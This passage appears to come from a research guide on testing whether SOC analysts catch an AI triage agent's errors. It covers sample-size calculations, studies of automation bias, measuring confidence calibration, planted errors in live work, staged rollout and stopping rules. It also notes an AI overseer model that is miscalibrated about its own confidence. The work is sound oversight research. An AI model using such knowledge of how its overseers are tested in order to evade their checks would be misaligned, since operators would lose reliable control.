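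The trial gave each analyst only one email that tested for missed attacks, so the difference is between about 26 of 56 people and 9 of 52. The order of the emails may also explain part of the difference. Analysts who saw verdicts met the wrongly cleared attack in a run of 20 emails that were otherwise all harmless, while the group without AI saw attacks scattered throughout. The third group could have settled this, but the paper does not give its results for these emails. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent, though that makes the unflattering result more credible.

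### How many people a test needs

Many tests are too small to detect a realistic improvement. For two separate groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is roughly:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

Here *d* is the size of the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power). For an effect of 0.18 standard deviations, *n* = 15.68 / 0.0324, or about 484 people per group. If operators' catch rates had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, an effect of that size would be an improvement of 3.6 points.

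| Effect (standard deviations) | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.18 | 484 |
| 0.35 | 128 |
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.8 | 25 |

Published calculations give similar numbers. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) calculates that detecting an effect of 0.35 takes 130 people per group, and *It makes you think* (2025) calculates about 26 for an effect of 0.8. The second study had only 12 people in each condition, which gave it a 47% chance of detecting even an effect of 0.8. A non-significant result from a study that small is very weak evidence that there is no difference.

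A test needs fewer people if everyone uses both displays, because differences in skill between people then largely cancel out. In *Bloom* (2025), a study of an app for changing habits, 54 people were enough to detect a change of 0.39 standard deviations within the same people, but a difference between two groups had to be 0.78 to be detected. The final Magentic-UI study, in which 12 people used both displays, was therefore more informative than its size suggests, though it was still too small to rule out a useful improvement.

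Giving each person more cases also helps, up to a point. Ten analysts who each judge 20 AI errors make 200 judgements, but these are less informative than one judgement from each of 200 people. The number of different errors matters too, because if all ten analysts see the same two, the test mostly measures how hard those two are to spot.

### Who takes part

Results from online workers may exaggerate how much analysts rely on AI. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* found weaker evidence of automation bias among experts on realistic tasks. Five of the studies that did find the bias recruited paid online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others recruited experts but gave them tasks unlike their own work. Only 12 of the 41 papers the survey reviewed tested their system with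 the kind of expert it was meant for.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of expertise. Most of the studies that found bias asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging something that has already happened. Experts doing familiar work differ from online workers in motivation as well as knowledge.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. The two groups failed to follow correct advice about equally often (44.4% and 45.1%).

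These percentages are shares of all rounds, including those where the AI's advice was right. In rounds where the advice was wrong, an estimated 8.3% of cadets' answers and 18.2% of the public's followed it, according to the paper's statistical model. The figures for correct advice are harder to interpret because, judging by the published counts, they appear to include people whose first answer already matched the advice and who had no reason to switch.

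Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' advantage, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets had also done better in the practice rounds (77% correct, compared with 52% for the public). The model adjusts for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but the public came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, while the cadets took it in 2025. The cadets were also students, so the study is better evidence on who can stand in for operators in experiments than on how experienced operators behave.

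Expertise may not reliably protect people from wrong verdicts. Participants in Bono's trial were professionals doing a familiar kind of task, with pay that depended on speed and accuracy, and the wrong verdicts still misled many of them. Benk and Miller found that people who knew more about the task did it better, but their knowledge had no effect on their response bias. They describe this as a finding about experts, though their participants were members of the public solving word puzzles.

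Seniority is a poor measure of expertise. In Bono's trial, analysts with less than a year's experience found 8 to 9 percentage points more of the attacks than more experienced analysts did, probably because junior staff spend more of their day on reported emails. A SOC should test the people who will use the display, and record their role, years of experience and how often they do the task being tested.

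### Trust ratings and confidence

A trust questionnaire cannot replace such a test because it does not record what people do when the AI is wrong. The cadets' average trust score was 0.61 out of 1 and the public's was 0.59, yet the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. Within each group, trust did not predict who would follow wrong advice. Rajhans's "trust calibration" score has the same limitation.

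Questionnaires are still useful for finding out why people avoid a display or what annoys them about it. They should come after the test cases, because questions about trust could make people more suspicious than usual.

Operators' confidence is worth measuring only if it is recorded for each decision, alongside the correct answer. After each case, the operator can estimate the chance that their decision is right, from 50% to 100%. The SOC then compares the average estimate with the share of decisions that were right, separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong.

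Suppose users of display B are 90% sure of every decision and right 87% of the time. Overall, they look well calibrated. But they are right on only 40% of the 20 wrong outputs, so they are overconfident by 50 percentage points on the cases that matter most. A new display that widens this gap produces false confidence, even if overall accuracy improves.

Chen and colleagues found the same problem in one of their AI overseers. It reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected correct work and 94.9 when it rightly accepted it. Another model's confidence was almost 16 points lower when it wrongly rejected correct work, so a person could have taken a low score as a reason to check the work. A SOC that has a second model review its agent's work should put that model through the same test as its operators.

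### A small team

Ordinary SOCs can't supply 484 analysts per group, and they don't have time to run an experiment during a shift. Banstola and colleagues decided that a controlled experiment was not feasible in the university SOC because they wanted to disrupt its work as little as possible. Six of the ten analysts who worked there during the trial used the Companion, and two of those six accounted for 81 of the 108 tickets.

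A small team can test a new display on past cases, away from the live queue. Each analyst judges one set of cases with the new display and another with the old one. Half the analysts start with the new display, and the set judged with it varies between analysts. If each set has 20 wrong outputs and 40 correct ones, and each case takes three minutes, the test takes six hours per person, which a SOC can spread over several weeks.

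With ten analysts, such a test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about one standard deviation of the difference between each analyst's two scores. It can therefore reveal serious harm but would probably miss a modest benefit. Several SOCs that use the same product could run the same cases and combine their results, or the vendor could run the cases and publish the catch rates.

### Planted cases and a staged introduction

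Testing operators on past cases can't show whether they stay attentive at the end of a long shift, so the SOC also needs a few planted errors in live work. Bono's method of swapping verdicts and explanations is a good start, but in a real console the trace has to match too. If the explanation mentions a newsletter and the trace shows a fake login page, the operator may recognise the case as planted rather than catch the error. The agent's real past errors are better than invented ones, which include only mistakes that somebody thought of.

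Someone outside the shift should keep the list of planted cases and be reachable at all times. That person has to step in before an operator disables an account because of a planted case. The SOC must also keep planted cases out of its incident figures and the agent's training data.

The introduction can then go in stages:

1. Analysts judge past cases with the old and new displays.
2. The new display runs in the background while staff decide with the old one, to expose missing data and technical faults.
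3. A few analysts use it on live alerts, with planted errors, while the agent can only read data.
4. The whole team uses it, and only then does the SOC consider letting the agent act.

Banstola and colleagues took a similar approach. The two researchers used the Companion for their own tickets until they were comfortable relying on it, then offered it to analysts the managers considered experienced. Starting with experienced analysts limits the damage from an early fault, but the results may not hold for newcomers. Newcomers therefore need their own round of past cases before they get the display.

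The most important choice in a staged rollout is the criterion for moving to the next stage. Mohsin and colleagues describe a SOC assistant called CyberAlly that gained autonomy as it proved accurate and analysts' trust in it grew. Accuracy is a good reason to give an AI more autonomy, but growing trust is a poor one, because it may mean that analysts have stopped checking the AI's work. Moving to the next stage should depend on the share of the AI's errors that operators catch.

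### Fair treatment of staff

Secretly testing staff on their mistakes is likely to lose their cooperation. They should know that planted cases exist, roughly how many there will be and who will see the results, but not when the cases will appear. In the university SOC, an ethics board approved the study, everyone gave consent, and analysts could choose whether to use the Companion. A commercial SOC may have no such board, but it can still let staff keep their results out of the study.

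Managers should not use individual scores for pay, promotion or discipline. Doing so would be unfair and would spoil the test, because an analyst who expects blame for missing a planted error can avoid it by rejecting almost everything, which changes response bias without improving sensitivity. In a team of six, even anonymous scores can be easy to trace, so someone outside the management line should hold the individual data and report only totals. If most of the team misses the same planted error, the display probably hides information they needed to catch it.

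### Results that should stop a rollout

A SOC should write down its stopping rules before it sees any results, because by then it will have spent money on the display and somebody will want to keep it. Any of these should stop a rollout:

- Operators catch clearly fewer AI errors than they do without the display.
- Their confidence in the errors they miss goes up.
- The total cost of misses and false rejections rises at the SOC's own error rate.
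- Operators miss a real attack because the display hid or misstated a failed check.

A small test can fail to detect a serious fall in oversight. Suppose that operators catch 24 of 40 planted errors with the old display and 16 of 40 with the new one. This difference is not statistically significant by the usual standard, so a vendor could truthfully report that the test found no significant harm. But the best estimate is that operators miss 60% of errors with the new display, compared with 40% with the old one. Until testing shows that a serious fall is unlikely, the SOC should keep the old display or collect more data.

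A display that passes once also needs to be retested. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, point out that such tests take money and expertise, and that it is unclear how often to repeat them after system updates or staff changes. They contrast these tests with checklists, which are cheap but can confirm that a stop button exists without showing that anyone would press it in time. A reasonable compromise is to use a checklist for routine changes and repeat the test on past cases whenever the model, the display or a large part of the team changes. The SOC needs to hold back some cases for these repeat tests, because an operator who remembers the invoice email will catch the error without looking at the screen.
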